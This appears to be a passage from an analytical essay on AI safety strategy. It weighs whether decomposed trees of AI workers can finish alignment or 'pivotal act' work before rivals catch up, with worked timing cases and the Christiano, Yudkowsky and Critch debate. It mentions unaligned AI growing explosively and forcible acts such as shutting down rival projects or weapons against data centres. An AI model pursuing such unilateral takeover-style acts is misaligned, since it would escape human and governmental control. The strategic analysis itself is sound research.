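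These figures are only a rough guide to the window. The nearest rival to an American company is probably another American company. In the ranking that Tom's Hardware cites, nearly all the leading Western developers come between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. The figures also measure the gap while every developer is still advancing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important gap is the one that would exist if the leader slowed down. Chinese developers have their own chips, researchers and data, but they also benefit from smuggled chips and from training on the output of American models.

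Suppose the leader stops while a rival is six months behind. The rival needs a year to catch up if its pace halves because it depended on the leader, or three months if its own AIs double its pace.

People may also disagree about how much of a lead they can safely give up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Decision-makers who never feel far enough ahead may allow a careful method much less time than they have.

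### Whether there is one deadline at all

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger in many ways, none of which has to be decisive alone, including advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. He also thinks that a company powerful enough to restrict everybody's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

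On this view, throughput matters more than it does for a pivotal act. If a thousand safety studies run at the same time and each takes a month, they produce a thousand results in a month, and each is useful even if some of the others fail. But the research may still arrive too late. Christiano agrees that the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, and perhaps within months.

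The two also disagree about what a tree could do. Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train an AI on millions of cheap, safe tasks and then have it do something as hard as building nanotechnology. Christiano replies that early transformative systems will probably work this way, learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining those abilities in large collaborative projects. If so, the rival in the relative test may also use a tree, and splitting the task would delay both sides. Christiano also expects checking work to be much easier than producing it in almost every field, which would keep the checks on the critical path short.

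Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, so they do not settle the matter. The Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence that large teams of AIs can do very hard intellectual work in days, but every member of the team was a highly capable model.

Yudkowsky's main objection to weak pivotal acts would apply even to a tree that answered instantly. He argues that no system able to stop all other dangerous AI projects is weak enough to be harmless. A tree that could do this would be powerful as a whole, even if each piece were weak. Its designers could still argue that they had checked every piece, but not that the system was safe because it couldn't do much.

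Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, objects to planning such acts at all. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) argues that intending to shut down all other AI projects by force harms the institutions that adopt this intention. *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* explains that other laboratories would fear that the laboratory with the plan might destroy the world by mistake, and would become more desperate to get there first. The length of the window would then depend on the plan. If a leak of the plan cut the window from six months to three, the example tree with chains of five would no longer fit.

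A commenter answered that Critch had not shown these problems to be worse than those of getting the major governments to carry out an effective act together. Critch replied that nobody can judge the act separately from the fear that preparing for it would cause. Critch's proposal, to reach safety through many acts by many institutions, avoids some of that fear but requires more co-ordination, and the institutions also need time to agree.

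*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the term "AI defence system", which leaves open what form the protection would take. Such a system may have to respond to attacks for years. It would have to pass the relative test again for each attack, and a 17-hour answer could be far too slow even if it was fast enough for a single act.

### Research that needs serial time

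Alignment research may have a long critical path. The researcher Nate Soares illustrates this with an invented example in which the problem takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, while the other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years and can't be divided further. Even with unlimited researchers, the whole job would take 25 years, which is 40 times faster than one researcher working alone.

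In this example, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so also produces all 900 years of divisible research. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that work that speeds up AI is justified because it also produces a lot of alignment research. Most of that research is work that many people can do in parallel, such as observing how existing models behave. He thinks the shortage is in theoretical work that needs the right concepts. In his reading of history, a field often has to build on flawed concepts until a new generation knows enough to replace them.

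AIs doing research might go through such a sequence much faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies of a model can share code and experimental records immediately, without years of education. If AIs did the same thinking 50 times as fast as people, 25 years would shrink to six months. If half of the 25 years went to experiments that ran no faster, the total would still be 12 years and nine months.

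In a comment on *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Nathan Helm-Burger proposes having a hundred or a thousand small teams attempt the serial work at once, assuming that about 1% will succeed. If their chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one. The deadline must still allow enough time for the successful team to finish its own chain of work. Teams of AIs may also be far from independent. Trammell points out that copies of one model share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

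Trammell writes mainly about what happens once AIs can do all research and development. Economic models usually assume that technology can advance at any speed given enough researchers. He instead caps research effort at the amount that current methods can use at once. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at the same time, but someone would have to develop it first.

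Rivals face this limit too. A company six months behind may not catch up quickly just by running more AI researchers, because its experiments also depend on earlier results. That gives everyone more time. However, a follower that learns from the leader's published results or models can skip experiments the leader had to run, so its critical path may be much shorter than the leader's.

### Leaves that faster inference does not shorten

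Some steps take the same time however quickly a model writes. A ship averaging 20 knots takes about 12 days to cover the 5,700 nautical miles from Shanghai to Los Angeles. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days. A study of whether a treatment still works after a year takes at least a year. In a negotiation, the other side has to agree, and it may delay on purpose.

The longest such step in the roadmap is whole brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. This would let human minds work at the speed of AI. The roadmap gives a guess, with very low confidence, that emulation would take three to five years even with huge amounts of AI labour and perhaps trillions of dollars. It describes the idea as almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a year or less.

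Human understanding can also be a slow step. According to the roadmap, making AIs smarter beyond a certain level of ability would probably not speed up supervised safety research, because the AIs would have to wait until people understood the results well enough to trust them.

As in Amdahl's law, such steps limit the gain from making everything else faster. Someone in a hurry may be able to shorten the steps by other means, such as sending parts by air or buying them in advance. Better planning can also save time, since an extra day spent looking for a way to avoid shipping would save 11 days if it succeeded.

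### Three worked cases

The effect of faster models or more machines depends on what the critical path contains. The cases below calculate the span with the earlier recurrence, using invented but plausible times. Each starts with 100,000 machines and assumes that everything works the first time.

The digital task, which could be a review of a very large program, is the example tree with chains of two. Each leaf spends eight of its ten minutes writing and two running tests. Each higher node spends five minutes writing and one minute passing work on.

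The research problem has a fan-out of ten, four levels of splitting and chains of three. A leaf takes two hours of reasoning and six hours of experiment, and a higher node takes one hour of reasoning. The critical path contains 81 leaves and 40 higher nodes.

The physical project needs three rounds of design, construction and testing, each depending on the results of the one before. The design work in each round is decomposed into a tree like the one for the digital task. Making the parts then takes 10 days, shipping them takes 12, and assembling and testing them takes 5.

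| | Digital task | Research problem | Physical project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 17 hours | 28.7 days | 83.1 days |
| Largest part of the span | Writing (81%) | Experiments (71%) | Making, shipping and testing (97%) |
| Saved by ten times as many machines | Under 2 hours | Nothing | Under 6 hours |
| Span with tokens ten times as fast | 4.6 hours | 21.1 days | 81.6 days |

In the digital task, the leaf term of the recurrence accounts for 640 of the 1,018 minutes. Adding machines would hardly shorten the task because there are already so many, although it would help a team that started with only 1,000. Generating tokens ten times faster makes the task 3.7 times faster, and tests and handovers then take up most of the remaining time.

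The tree can finish the digital task with weeks to spare even on a one-month lead, so the relative test, finishing before a rival, is harder to pass. A rival who can do the job in an hour will finish first unless the tree starts at least 16 hours earlier.

The leaf term accounts for an even larger share of the research problem's span, 648 of 688 hours, and most of each leaf is an experiment. More machines do not shorten the span if they run the same plan, but they might if researchers used them to try many variants at once and so needed fewer rounds. If that cut each chain from three steps to two, the span would fall to six days, a much larger gain than faster token generation brings.

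The research problem would only just fit into a month. If a person also had to spend four hours understanding each higher node's result before work continued, the span would grow to 35.3 days and the work would miss the deadline. A four-month pause would allow four complete attempts in a row without that extra reading, or three with it.

The relative test is more worrying here, because a more capable rival may choose better experiments as well as think faster. Suppose the rival's system reasons ten times as fast, does not need to split the task, and needs only 16 experiments in sequence instead of 81. It would finish in 4.1 days, so the tree would need a head start of more than three weeks. Most of the time saved would come from running 65 fewer experiments.

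In the physical project, the recurrence describes only the designs, which take about two of the 83 days. Making the parts next to the test site would remove the shipping and cut the total to 47 days. Replacing one of the three rounds with a simulator would cut it to 55 days, and doing both would cut it to 31. The project already fits into three months, but even with both changes it would miss a one-month deadline.

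In this case, if the rival's system designs each version in an hour, it finishes after 81.1 days, only two days before the tree. A tree with a head start of two days or more would therefore pass the relative test, provided the rival needs as many rounds as the tree and cannot build faster.

### Planning before the emergency

The strongest argument for using a slow tree is that a team can do most of the work before the window opens. In the physical project, a team that completed two of the three rounds in advance would have 27.7 days of work left, which fits into a month. Parts of the research may not depend on how an emergency begins, so they could also be done early.

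But plans can go out of date. Suppose changes that invalidate a plan occur at random, once every τ days on average, and each forces the planners to start again from the beginning. If the plan takes T days without interruption, the expected time to finish it is

τ × (e^(T/τ) − 1)

If such a change happens every 30 days on average, the example tree with chains of three takes 7.4 days instead of 6.6. The tree with chains of five would take more than five years instead of 125 days. Starting early does not help if making the plan takes much longer than the typical time between changes.

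In the worst case, the system has to start again from nothing, though records of what each result depends on would save some of the work. But if a change alters an early result in a long chain, most of the chain may need to be redone. A broad tree with short chains is therefore easier to repair as well as faster to run. Preparation can be useful even when the plan is abandoned. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* treats planning as a way to prepare people for decisions they can't yet foresee.

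Planners also can't rehearse everything. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky observes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because other people will notice. A team can test software in private, but others may see a large construction project, and the team can only guess how they will react until the real attempt.

Critch's objection makes early preparation even riskier, because preparing may itself cause the changes that make the plan out of date. Rivals who discover the preparations could hurry, hide their work or move it. The risk depends on what the planners prepare. The roadmap's suggestions for using AI to buy time include technology for verifying international agreements and research into weapons that could destroy data centres. Either might lengthen the window, but a rival would have far more reason to speed up after learning about the weapons than about the verification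 technology.
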